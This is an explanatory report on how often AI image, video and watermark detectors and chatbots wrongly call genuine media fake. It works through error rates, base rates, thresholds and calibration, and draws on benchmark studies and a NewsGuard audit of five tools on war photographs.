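# When AI Systems Call Genuine Evidence Fake: Error Rates, Consequences and How to Weigh Them

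## What it means to call genuine evidence fake, and how the error is counted

In February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Days later, the country's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, fresh graves. The photograph was authentic, but opposition accounts called it AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). People now often use software to check whether a picture is real. They upload it to a website that scores it for signs of AI, look for a hidden watermark, or ask a chatbot. Sometimes the software labels a genuine picture as fake.

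A photo, video or recording is genuine if it shows what the person presenting it says it shows and nobody has generated or materially altered it. Calling a genuine item fake is a false accusation, and calling a fake item genuine is a missed fake. A tool that rarely makes one of these errors can still make the other very often.

Wrongly calling evidence fake matters partly because of the liar's dividend, a term from 2018 for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. An AI system's wrong verdict may add to that benefit by giving the person a technical-looking result to cite.

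### Four verdicts that pass for one

The clearest false accusation is calling a photograph AI-generated when it came from a camera and nobody retouched it with AI, because that verdict is wrong under any definition of "AI-generated". Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested for this error on behalf of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They ran 15 images of the US-Iran war, from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press, through five commercial detectors, and some of the detectors called untouched images AI-generated.

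Matters are less clear when someone has used AI to sharpen a genuine picture, brighten it or blur its background. These are light edits: they leave the meaning of the picture intact. An AFP report that The Express Tribune (2026) carried describes a photo of a pilot, linked to the day when Kuwait mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. The photo contained the watermark that Google's AI tools leave. But a video showed the same scene, satellite imagery confirmed the place, and AFP found an earlier copy on Telegram that matched in everything except that it was blurry. Verification tools judged the blurry copy real. Somebody had apparently run a genuine photo through an AI enhancer. The watermark reading was correct, and anyone who concluded from it that the scene was invented would have been wrong. (The sharpened face is another matter. Detail that was absent from the blurry copy is no help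 in identifying the pilot, so an edit that is light for one purpose may not be for another.)

Companies disagree about whether their products should flag real images altered with AI. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of the detection company ScamAI, told Blachez and colleagues that if its model finds an AI filter on a real image, "we will still classify it as an AI-manipulated image". David Lissmyr, the founder of the rival Sightengine, said that its base model is meant to flag only images that are fully generated or heavily edited. Flagging the same brightened press photo would therefore be correct by ScamAI's standard but a false positive by Sightengine's. Watermarks are ambiguous in the same way. Google told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that its watermark cannot show whether AI made a whole image or only modified an existing one, according to *A fact checker's guide to spotting if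 something is AI*. The wording of results also tends not to distinguish the two. Full Fact (2026) found Google's tool reporting that five images shared by politicians were "made or edited" with AI, though the people who had posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

An evaluator has to decide whether lightly edited pictures count as genuine or fake before calculating error rates. Counting them as genuine gives a strict detector a high false accusation rate, while counting them as fake makes a lenient detector seem to miss many fakes. Blachez and colleagues avoided this choice by making two altered versions of each of their 15 images, one with better lighting and a blurred background and one with a changed meaning. They then reported results separately for the originals and each type of alteration.

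Wrong attribution is a different error, in which the system accepts that a picture is a real photograph but assigns it to another place, date or event. When a photo of a girl begging for food in Gaza spread online, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, said it was taken in Iraq in 2014, the German broadcaster DW reported. Gemini and Grok reportedly assigned the Minab graves to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI. For someone asking whether an event happened, "this is an old photo from elsewhere" discredits the evidence as much as "this is AI" does. Most detector statistics leave out this error, because a test that checks only whether a picture is real or generated would mark both answers correct, since both photographs are real.

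A final kind of error is to call a true claim false because the image accompanying it is AI-generated. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that an AI label indicates how an image was made, not whether its content reflects reality. If a true news story carries an AI-made illustration, the label on the illustration is accurate, but a reader or chatbot that rejects the story because of it is mistaken. The reverse error is to call real footage fake because its message seems untrustworthy. In May 2025 a video showed people cheering as they queued for food at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, and many users called it AI-generated. The forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot judge the footage real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the organisation, deceptive.

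Researchers who build test sets face the same difficulty. For the political deepfake benchmark in *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) labelled hybrid items, such as real war footage with a false caption, by the "dominant communicative intent" of the whole. They also told labellers to generally treat memes and cartoons as fake. This is defensible in a study of misinformation, but a detector that looks for traces of AI can be marked wrong for classifying an image made without AI as real.

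### How each kind of system arrives at its answer

A detector is a model, usually trained by machine learning, that looks for traces of generation too faint for people to see. It outputs a score, often presented as the probability that the item is AI-generated. Somebody then picks a threshold, the score at which an item is labelled fake. Blachez and colleagues counted any score of 50% or more as an AI verdict, and Lin and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it need not be the midpoint, though an ordinary user is likely to assume it is.

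Many detectors take only still images, so Lin and colleagues extracted ten frames from each video for them. If any frame scored above 0.5, they averaged only the frames above 0.5, which guarantees that the video is called fake. They chose this rule to avoid missing a single manipulated frame, but it can also raise the error rate on genuine videos. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine frames, and its errors on different frames were independent, it would call about 40% of genuine ten-frame videos fake. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still at least 5%.

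Detectors mistake camera pictures for fakes largely because the pictures they learned from differ from the pictures people send them. Lin and colleagues compared the genuine images in their collection, political images from social media, with those behind standard laboratory datasets. One laboratory source consists of sharp portraits at 1024 by 1024 pixels, while the social media images were often heavily compressed and mostly of low resolution. *TRIED*, a report by anlen and Wojciak (2025) for the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes how platforms re-encode each upload and how repeated sharing alters a file further. Detectors work best on high-resolution files close to the original, which fact-checkers seldom have. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of the detection company ZeroGPT, told Blachez and colleagues that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can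 all lead to false flags, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

A detector can be wrong even when it gives a high score. Hive, another commercial detector, gave 96.9% to a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister in a café, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Such a score can be read as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that about 97 in 100 of the items it scores at 97% are fake. A detector that is well calibrated on one collection of pictures may not be on another if the generators, the compression or the share of fakes changes. Lin and colleagues add that users of these tools usually have no reliable answers to check the scores against, which is why they use a detector.

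A watermark reader searches a picture for a specific signal that a generator's operator put there, rather than judging the picture's general look. The best-known scheme is Google's SynthID, launched in 2023, which hides a pattern that people cannot see. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's technical account of the image version, describes a method that adds the mark after generation and works with any image generator, so other companies can adopt it. Using the reader still involves judgement, and the paper lists deciding what counts as a positive and when the system should abstain among the problems of deployment.

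Users often reach the watermark reader through a chatbot, which can add errors of its own. When a user uploads a file to Gemini and asks about SynthID, Gemini calls the reader and reports the result. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when he uploaded a second file in the same conversation, Gemini kept repeating the result for the first. After he uploaded an AI-made image, Gemini reported that a photo from his own phone was watermarked. Google fixed the fault in July 2026.

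Provenance records document a file's history. Under the main standard, C2PA, software attaches signed data stating which tool made the file, who its author was and how it was edited. Anyone can use the signature to check whether the record has changed since it was signed. Unlike a watermark that marks AI output, a C2PA record can also support the claim that a picture is authentic.

Chatbots with vision have no single method for judging a picture. The model interprets the picture, may search the web for related material, and composes an answer from what it has. The search can help a great deal when a news agency has published the same photo with a date, but it can also turn up a similar picture of something else and lead to a wrong attribution. The model can also invent details. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Google's tools to create a picture of Donald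 Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly reported that the image was generated or edited, but it also said that the "original photograph", without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at a Florida golf club, which it named. Novak could find no such photograph.

### What a missing mark means

Since October 2026, anyone with a suitable account has been able to check images and videos for SynthID on a public website, which covers tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. When Novak uploaded a fake made with Grok, the site reported no SynthID and added: "It is unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner." A further note said that another organisation might have generated it, or that a partner might have done so before adopting the watermark. The answer was accurate, but Novak expects many people to read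 it as "real".

An observation helps distinguish genuine pictures from fakes only to the extent that it is more common in one group than in the other. Camera pictures carry no SynthID mark, but neither do fakes from generators that don't use it. A missing mark is therefore evidence that a picture didn't come from a few companies' tools, but it reveals almost nothing about whether another tool made it. Schenk likewise says that the mark very strongly indicates that AI had some part in the file, while its absence may just mean that someone used a different tool.

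Missing provenance records are weaker evidence still. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that a screenshot is enough to remove C2PA data and that platforms that do not support the standard may strip it. A genuine photo shared on such a platform can lose its provenance record, and so can a fake. It would be a mistake to trust a file because it lacks an AI label or to condemn one because it lacks proof that it came from a camera.

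### The outcome table and the two error rates

Once an evaluator has determined which items are genuine and which are fake, a system that must label each item "genuine" or "fake" can produce four outcomes.

| | The item is fake | The item is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: "fake"** | Caught fake (true positive) | False accusation (false positive) |
| **Verdict: "genuine"** | Missed fake (false negative) | Correct clearance (true negative) |

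The false accusation rate is the number of false accusations divided by the number of genuine items. The miss rate is the number of missed fakes divided by the number of fake items. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so adding a thousand fakes to a test doesn't change the false accusation rate.

Some systems can also decline to give a verdict. Incode, a commercial detector designed for identity checks, rejects pictures in which it finds no face or only a very small one, and Lin and colleagues calculated its results only on the pictures it accepted. That is reasonable as long as readers know about the exclusions, since a tool that declines hard cases will look better than one that attempts them all.

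The names of the error rates are easy to misread. "False positive" means a false accusation when "fake" is the positive class, but a missed fake when "genuine" is. "False acceptance" usually means that a system accepted a fake as real, which is also a missed fake. Lin and colleagues report a false acceptance rate for every system they tested. LLaVA-v1.5-13B called everything fake and had a rate of 0%, so the rate must measure missed fakes. Yet Lin and colleagues interpret the 65.96% rate of Hive's video detector as "a strong tendency to misclassify real videos as fake", which is the opposite error.

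The published numbers show instead that Hive's weakness in this test was letting fakes through. LLaVA called all 173 videos fake and was right for 81.5% of them, so the results must be based on 141 fakes and 32 genuine videos. (The text of the paper gives 146 and 27, which do not fit the reported percentages.) Hive's miss rate of 65.96% then means that it missed 93 fakes and caught 48. Its accuracy of 44.51% means 77 correct verdicts, so it must also have cleared 29 genuine videos. It therefore wrongly called three of the 32 genuine videos fake, a false accusation rate of about 9%. The paper doesn't give this rate for any system, so readers have to calculate it from the other figures.

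### Why the share of fakes changes everything

A user who sees the word "fake" needs to know how likely that verdict is to be wrong. Neither rate gives this probability, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items people actually check.

Suppose a tool that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items checks 10,000 items. If 5% are fake, there are 500 fakes and 9,500 genuine items. The tool flags 450 of the fakes and 950 of the genuine items, so 68% of its 1,400 flags are wrong. If half the items are fake, the same tool flags 4,500 fakes and 500 genuine items, so only 10% of its flags are wrong.

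| Share of fakes among 10,000 items | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Accusations that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 92% | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 10% | 90% |

With F for the false accusation rate, M for the miss rate and B for the base rate, the general formula is:

Share of accusations that are wrong = F(1 − B) ÷ [F(1 − B) + (1 − M)B]

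The numerator counts the genuine items that the tool flags, and the denominator counts everything it flags. When B is small, 1 − B is close to one, so even a modest F produces more false accusations than there are fakes to catch. If 5% of items are fake, the tool in the example would have to cut its false accusation rate from 10% to about 0.5%, while still catching 90% of fakes, for nine in ten of its accusations to be right.

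The last column of the table shows why headline accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead. Accuracy stays at 90% throughout, while the share of accusations that are wrong runs from 10% to 92%. With 5% fakes, a useless program that calls everything genuine would be 95% accurate. Lin and colleagues compared the detectors with a dummy program that calls everything fake, which gives it a false accusation rate of 100%. Because most of their collection was fake, the dummy did well, and only four of nine commercial image tools and none of three commercial video tools beat its accuracy.

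Vendors still advertise accuracy. AI or Not, one of the detectors in the NewsGuard test, cites 98.9% on its website, based on the company's own evaluation on a public dataset of real and AI-generated images. If half of that dataset was genuine, the figure could describe a tool that never calls a genuine picture fake but misses 2.2% of fakes, or one that catches every fake but also calls 2.2% of genuine pictures fake. If 5% of the pictures checked were fake, every picture the first tool called fake would be fake, but nearly 30% of those the second called fake would be genuine.

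Test sets are also a poor guide to the base rate of fakes that users face. About 86% of the images used in Lin and colleagues' results were fake, because the images came from a database of suspected political deepfakes. With that mix, fewer than 2% of the example tool's "fake" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 68% for a user checking pictures of which one in twenty is fake.

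## Benchmark tests: how detectors perform on genuine images, video and audio

A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with known answers, on which researchers run several detectors. It can measure how often detectors call genuine items fake only if it contains genuine items, and some well-known collections contain none. Lin and colleagues list three image datasets made up entirely of fakes: GenData, MMFakeBench and DF40. A program that calls everything fake would score 100% on any of them. A benchmark that Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS built together reportedly consists mostly of generated material, so a high score on it would mainly show that a detector catches fakes. Researchers can add genuine items from elsewhere, but these may differ from the fakes in file format, size or source, and a detector may learn those differences instead of signs of fakery.

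Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of genuine and fake material that circulated online in 2024, was an early large attempt to test detectors outside the laboratory. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *VendorBench-100* that detectors, including commercial ones, were markedly less accurate on it than vendors' marketing suggests. Both generators and detectors have changed since, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest. Several newer tests include few genuine items. VendorBench-100 has 79 fakes and 21 genuine images, so one mistake on a genuine image changes the false accusation rate by almost five percentage points. Lin and colleagues used 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos. A tool that wrongly flags 9% of genuine images would still clear all 32 about one time in twenty.

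### Photographs

Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial image tools in September 2025. For most of them, the published accuracy and miss rate again imply a false accusation rate. Reality Defender's 93.51% accuracy and 5.53% miss rate imply that it wrongly called four of the 32 genuine images fake, or 12.5%. The same arithmetic gives one of 32 each for Hive and AI or Not. A tool named Deepfake Detector wrongly flagged none but missed 117 of 200 fakes.

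The twelve academic detectors in the test did much worse on genuine images. They work on faces, so Lin and colleagues left out pictures in which their software found no face. That left 188 images, of which only 15 were genuine. Each academic detector wrongly called at least six of those 15 fake, and F3Net called all of them fake. F3Net was also the only academic detector that Lin and colleagues found to be more accurate than their dummy program, which called every image fake. A detector by the company Kitware, from a US government research programme, labelled all 15 genuine images correctly but caught only one of the 173 fakes.

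*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of free tool. Forensic platforms produce overlays, such as a map of how parts of a picture respond to recompression, which a person must interpret to reach a verdict. Automated classifiers return "real" or "fake" with a confidence score. Two investigators with law enforcement experience ran 100 images through three forensic platforms and 150 other images through three classifiers.

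An investigator using InVID & WeVerify, a forensic platform, wrongly called 23 of 37 genuine images fake, or 62.2%. This rate reflects the investigator's judgement as well as the tool's output. The "real" images also included both edited and unedited photographs, and the tool may have correctly detected edits in some of the 23. The figure therefore can't be read as the error rate for untouched photographs, but it is still a warning against treating a bright patch on an overlay as proof of manipulation.

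The classifiers had the opposite weakness. All three correctly identified more than 91% of the 60 genuine images. DecopyAI wrongly flagged only about four of them but missed 52% of the fakes. The genuine images came from research collections such as CelebA and FFHQ, which developers often use to train detectors. The makers of these classifiers don't disclose their training data. If it included those collections, the classifiers would probably do worse on unfamiliar photographs.

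### Video and audio

AI or Not wrongly flagged one of Lin and colleagues' 32 genuine images, but 19 of their 32 genuine videos. A company's good results on photographs therefore don't guarantee good results on video. The academic detectors each wrongly flagged 21 to 28 of the 28 genuine videos in which the software found faces.

Part of the academic result comes from Lin and colleagues' rule that a whole video counts as fake if one frame looks suspicious. Each frame took the score of its highest-scoring face, so a detector had dozens of chances to make a mistake on a genuine video of a crowd. Photographs were scored the same way. If a detector wrongly flagged 20% of genuine faces, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 49% of genuine photographs with three faces.

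A larger video study began in early 2025, when a US judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. They swapped other people's faces into a real video he had sent, and the detectors they tried missed the fakes. This led the researchers to ask how detectors handle ordinary phone footage, with its moving cameras and small or half-hidden faces. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, collected 500 genuine videos that volunteers had recorded at home and made a face-swapped version of each. For comparison they took 500 genuine and 500 fake clips, originally from YouTube, from the test portion of DF40. They then ran 95 detectors on both sets.

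The average detector was right 61% of the time on the YouTube clips and 54% on the home videos, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Human participants averaged 74% and 78%. Postiglione and colleagues also combined the 95 detectors into one ensemble, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. They report its accuracy and its F1 score, which reflects both how many fakes a system catches and how many of its "fake" verdicts are right. Together these figures imply that the ensemble wrongly flagged about 19% of genuine YouTube clips and between 60% and 67% of genuine home videos. The counts in the paper are consistent with results for 779 of the 1,000 home videos, so the second figure is based on about 400 genuine ones. Both tests used the same detectors and threshold on different kinds of footage.

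The largest errors followed the same pattern. Postiglione and colleagues looked for videos on which an ensemble's score was wrong by more than 0.7, for example a genuine video with a fake score above 0.7. The detector ensemble made eight such errors that the human ensemble did not, and all eight were genuine videos called fake. The human ensemble made 27 that the detectors did not, and 22 of them were fakes called real. Averaging the two ensembles' scores removed all of these errors but did not improve accuracy on the home videos, which was 93% for people alone and 92% for people and detectors combined.

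These tests provide almost no evidence about audio detection. Lin and colleagues removed videos that paired genuine pictures with fake audio, and Postiglione and colleagues tested only face swaps. Audio detectors rely on different traces, so the video figures can't be used to estimate how often genuine voice recordings are wrongly called fake.

| Test | System | Genuine items | Wrongly called fake | Fakes missed |
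|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, images | Reality Defender | 32 | 4 (13%) | 6% |
| | Hive | 32 | 1 (3%) | 19% |
| | AI or Not | 32 | 1 (3%) | 12% |
| | F3Net | 15 | 15 (100%) | 3% |
| Lin and colleagues, videos | AI or Not | 32 | 19 (59%) | 17% |
| | Hive | 32 | 3 (9%) | 66% |
| | Twelve academic detectors | 28 | 21 to 28 (75–100%) | 2–8% |
| Rettinger and colleagues, images | InVID & WeVerify | 37 | 23 (62%) | 17% |
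| | DecopyAI | 60 | about 4 (7%) | 52% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, videos | 95 detectors combined, YouTube clips | about 500 | about 19% | about 8% |
| | 95 detectors combined, home videos | about 400 | 60–67% | 5–20% |

Most systems in the table that rarely miss fakes also flag a large share of genuine items as fake. The best commercial image tools keep both error rates fairly low, but 32 genuine images are too few to rank these tools against each other.

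### Why detectors flag genuine media

A detector learns from examples labelled real and fake, and it can use any difference between the two groups, including ones unrelated to AI. It wrongly flags genuine items as fake when they share a feature that was more common among the fake examples.

One such feature is a lack of fine detail. Many image generators first produce a compressed code, then turn it into pixels with the decoder half of an autoencoder, a program that converts images to code and back. Running a generated image through the same autoencoder again hardly changes it, whereas a camera picture changes more. The detector AEROBLADE measures this change. But a slightly blurred photograph also changes little, because it has less detail to lose. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) set AEROBLADE's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary genuine photographs in GenImage, a standard benchmark. At that threshold,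 AEROBLADE flagged 48% of genuine photographs from the same source after they were mildly blurred. On two other benchmarks, it flagged 23% and 25% of the blurred photographs.

Pandey avoided most of this problem in his own detector by including blurred genuine photographs in its training data. A version trained without them caught 8.6 percentage points more of the GenImage fakes, but the share of blurred genuine photographs it mislabelled as fake rose from 4.0% to 39.9%. A benchmark without blurred photographs would have shown only the improvement. Noise reduction in phone cameras also smooths away fine detail, so it could plausibly cause the same error, although Pandey tested only blur.

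Compression can also shift a detector's scores, but it doesn't affect all detectors equally. Pandey resaved 300 genuine photographs as lower-quality JPEGs, as a website might, without changing the thresholds. Two versions of his detector, which should have flagged 5% of genuine photographs, flagged between 14.9% and 18.6%. A different detector, SimLBR, stayed between 3.7% and 5.7% because it relies on broader features of a picture, which survive compression better.

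JPEG AI, a newer form of image compression, may be more troublesome. It uses neural networks to make much smaller files, and these networks leave traces similar to those of image generators. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that deepfake detectors tend to classify genuine images saved in this format as synthetic, while ordinary JPEG compression has roughly the opposite effect. Adding JPEG AI images to a detector's training data may help. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes another remedy, examining how the compressed code was rounded, which differs between a real picture in this format and a generated one.

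A detector can learn to judge images by their file format if the genuine and fake images in its training set were saved differently. In GenImage the genuine pictures are JPEG files and the fakes are PNG files, a format that loses no detail. A detector trained on them could learn that a picture without traces of JPEG compression is fake, and then flag a genuine photo that someone had saved as a PNG. Pandey saved every test image as a JPEG to remove this clue. He found a more obvious clue in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web. All of its 14,863 genuine images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 fakes is. A detector that labelled images of any other width fake would be almost perfectly accurate on Chameleon, but it would mislabel nearly every genuine photograph outside it. The detectors that Pandey tested gained little from this clue because they resize or crop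 their input first, but a detector that reads a file's dimensions could rely on it completely.

The evidence on noise and lighting is weaker. Postiglione and colleagues measured 20 visual qualities of their videos and checked which predicted detectors' accuracy. Detectors did worse on noisy videos in both the home recordings and the YouTube clips. They did worse on brighter videos only in the home recordings, and extreme lighting had no clear effect in either collection. Together, the 20 qualities explained only 9% to 14% of the variation in individual detectors' accuracy. The results combine genuine and fake videos, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from calling genuine videos fake.

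Some scenes seem to trigger false alarms even when the picture is genuine. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs several forensic tools on a picture and weighs their results. According to its instructions, heatmaps, which mark the suspicious parts of a picture, often light up wrongly on water ripples, foliage, sky and dense repeating patterns, so a mark on one face or object deserves more weight than marks scattered across a forest. This advice is based on earlier forensic work, and the instructions include no error rate for such scenes.

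Home videos are rare in training data, which may be why the detectors did so badly on them. The 95 detectors were trained on collections where faces are mostly frontal, well lit and easy to see. Faces unlike those in the training data could cause errors in the same way. Three of the academic detectors that Lin and colleagues tested were designed to treat demographic groups more equally, but they still wrongly flagged 23, 25 and 27 of the 28 genuine videos. With so few videos, the test can't show whether detectors wrongly flag videos of some groups of people more often than others.

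### What happens when the threshold moves

Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer genuine items but miss more fakes. Pandey measured both effects on GenImage at thresholds set to flag either 5% or 1% of genuine photographs. The last column applies those rates to a user for whom one picture in twenty is fake.

| Detector | Fakes caught at a 5% false accusation rate | Fakes caught at a 1% rate | Share of accusations that are wrong, at 5% and at 1% |
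|---|---|---|---|
| SimLBR | 85% | 74% | 53%, 20% |
| Pandey's image-only detector | 88% | 73% | 52%, 21% |
| AEROBLADE | 57% | 25% | 63%, 43% |

For SimLBR, the stricter setting lowers detection by 11 points but cuts the share of wrong accusations from more than half to a fifth. Someone deciding whether to call a news photograph fake would probably accept that trade-off, but a bank screening for fraud might not.

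Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks items without requiring a threshold, but users receive a verdict, which depends on one. Suppose a detector gives every fake a score above 0.95 and every genuine picture a score between 0.6 and 0.9. Its AUC is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 it calls every genuine picture fake. Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 systems and found a milder form of this problem in several, which ranked pictures well but made poor decisions at the threshold of 0.5. They recommend publishing specificity, the share of genuine items that a system clears, next to the AUC. They rank systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account correct and incorrect verdicts on both fake and genuine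 items. A program that calls everything fake would be 79% accurate on their benchmark but have a coefficient of zero.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, explain mathematically why a threshold that works for one generator can fail for another. A detector's raw output, before it becomes a probability, is a number called a logit. A logit of zero corresponds to a score of 50%. For an ideally trained detector:

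Logit = log [how typical the picture is of the training fakes ÷ how typical it is of the training genuine pictures] + log [share of fakes in training ÷ share of genuine pictures in training]

A threshold of zero produces the fewest errors only if both terms still hold when people use the detector. A new generator changes the first term. Its pictures lack some of the traces the detector learned, so they get lower scores and many pass as genuine. Yang and colleagues assume that the scores of a new generator's fakes all shift by about the same amount. If so, moving the threshold by a fixed amount, which they estimate from 100 images of the new kind, corrects the error.

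This worked well for some detectors. RINE, for example, was trained on images from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. In tests where about half the images were genuine and the rest came from another generator, GLIDE, the correction raised its accuracy from 53% to 97%. RINE could already tell genuine images from generated ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The correction can't help a detector that can't tell them apart. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no labelled images, but it lowered the accuracy of an older detector, CNNSpot, from 50% to 38% on images from the generator BigGAN.

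Two of the method's assumptions matter for false accusations. Yang and colleagues assume that genuine pictures look about the same in training and in use, but Pandey's recompressed photographs and Postiglione and colleagues' home videos show that this can be false. Yang and colleagues also choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a test with about equal numbers of genuine and fake images, which is a poor choice for a user who mostly checks genuine pictures. If a well-calibrated detector was trained on equal numbers of real and fake pictures, but 5% of the pictures people check are fake, the second term of the formula puts the threshold with the fewest total errors at a score of 95% rather than 50%.

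An operator could instead set the threshold using only genuine photographs, as Pandey did, by scoring several thousand of them and choosing the value that only 5% exceed. This controls the false accusation rate directly and doesn't require guessing which generator comes next. But the threshold works only for photographs similar to those used to set it. On Pandey's pooled set of camera photographs at various sizes, his detector flagged 14.6% of the largest ones instead of 5%.

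The miss rate remains unpredictable under this method. Pandey's test, which was not trained on any fakes, caught all images from the generator SDXL when it used the exact decoder that had produced them, but only 7% when it used a nearly identical version of that decoder. An operator who saw the second result might lower the threshold to catch more fakes, and would then wrongly flag more genuine photographs.

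### How much a confident score is worth

Trusting only confident verdicts might reduce false accusations. The instructions in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* give this some support, since they treat scores close to the threshold as more likely to be false alarms than very high scores. They also give more weight to a positive result when another tool of the same kind agrees.

Rettinger and colleagues found that DecopyAI's confidence averaged 94.02% for genuine images it wrongly called fake and 88.29% for fakes it correctly identified. The first average is based on about four images, so it doesn't establish that DecopyAI is generally more confident when it is wrong.

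Postiglione and colleagues, who had far more data, found that their detectors' average confidence on the home videos was 81.5% for correct verdicts and 79.8% for wrong ones, so a user could learn almost nothing from the difference. The detectors were right only 54% of the time. People's confidence was more informative, averaging 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong.

### Which items people check

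The genuine items in a benchmark are rarely a random sample of what people submit to detectors. Pandey's genuine images came from ImageNet (a large research collection), the web and a set of high-quality camera files. People usually check a picture because it looks odd or because they dislike what it shows. If smooth skin or strange light makes people suspicious and also misleads detectors, the false accusation rate will be higher on submitted pictures than on genuine pictures chosen at random.

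Lin and colleagues' collection comes closer to this situation because it includes authentic images and videos that people had already alleged to be fake. But it excludes items whose authenticity was too hard to establish, which are often the ones users most want checked. The collection is also mostly English-language material about US politics.

A benchmark usually runs each detector once and records the verdict, but a user can try several tools and keep the answer that suits them. If three tools each wrongly flag 10% of genuine pictures, and their errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one will call a given genuine picture fake. Tools trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure. Tests of detectors alone can't show how often users choose a verdict in this way.

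## Audits of public detection tools and watermark readers

An audit runs pictures of known origin through the public versions of detection tools and watermark readers. Audits are usually smaller than benchmarks, but they more closely match the situation of a person checking one news photo with a free account.

### Five tools and fifteen war photographs

For the NewsGuard audit of late April and early May 2026, Blachez and colleagues took their 15 war images from Reuters, the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Google Earth. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edit five of the images, once lightly and once heavily. The light edits improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy ones were modelled on false claims about the war, such as a missile sinking a ship or smoke rising from a nuclear facility. They then submitted all 45 images to five detectors,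 using the free or cheapest model of each.

| Tool | Genuine photos flagged | True rates that fit this result | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 (40%) | 20–64% | 14 (93%) | 12 (80%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 (20%) | 7–45% | 12 (80%) | 14 (93%) |
| AI or Not | 1 (7%) | 1–30% | 13 (87%) | 15 (100%) |
| Hive | 0 | 0–20% | 4 (27%) | 9 or 11 (60% or 73%) |
| Sightengine | 0 | 0–20% | 4 (27%) | 5 (33%) |

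Ten of the 75 verdicts on genuine photographs (13%) were wrong. Hive has two figures for heavy edits because the article reports that it caught nine of 15, which is 60%, but also gives its detection rate as 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15. The other results fit either figure.

The two tools that cleared every genuine photograph also missed more heavy edits than the other tools did. Sightengine passed ten of the 15 heavily edited pictures, whose meaning the auditors had changed. AI or Not wrongly flagged only one genuine photograph and missed no heavy edits, but it also flagged 13 of the 15 lightly edited photographs.

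The five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. For example, after the auditors added the words "No Kings" to a picture of an Iranian missile, three tools flagged it and two called it real. ScamAI flagged six genuine photographs, and the other tools produced four more false positives, possibly on the same photographs. The tools therefore disagreed on six to ten of the 15 genuine photographs and 25 to 29 of the 30 edited ones. Someone who ran one of these genuine war photographs through all five tools would have had a 40% to 67% chance of getting at least one "AI" verdict to post.

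The companies mostly blamed image quality. Dennis Ng of ScamAI said detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that the company could tune its models for particular uses to reduce false positives. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, chief executive of AI or Not, said low image quality can sometimes affect the result. Rawad Baroud of ZeroGPT also cited compression and resizing. The benchmark results on compressed and blurred photographs make these explanations plausible. But they are not reassuring, because the audit used images from established publishers, and copies on social media are usually of lower quality.

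### How much fifteen photographs can show

The third column of the table gives 95% intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. Each interval is roughly the range of false accusation rates that could plausibly have produced the result. Six errors in 15 are consistent with a true rate from about 20% to 64%, and even zero errors are consistent with a rate as high as about 20%. For example, a tool that wrongly flags 10% of genuine photographs would clear all 15 about one time in five.

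The audit provides some evidence that ScamAI makes more false accusations than Hive. They gave different verdicts on six genuine photographs, and ScamAI was wrong on all six. If both tools were equally prone to error, all six mistakes would fall on the same tool only one time in 32. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because ScamAI was the worst of the five tools and Hive was one of the best. The difference between ScamAI's six errors and ZeroGPT's three could easily be due to chance.

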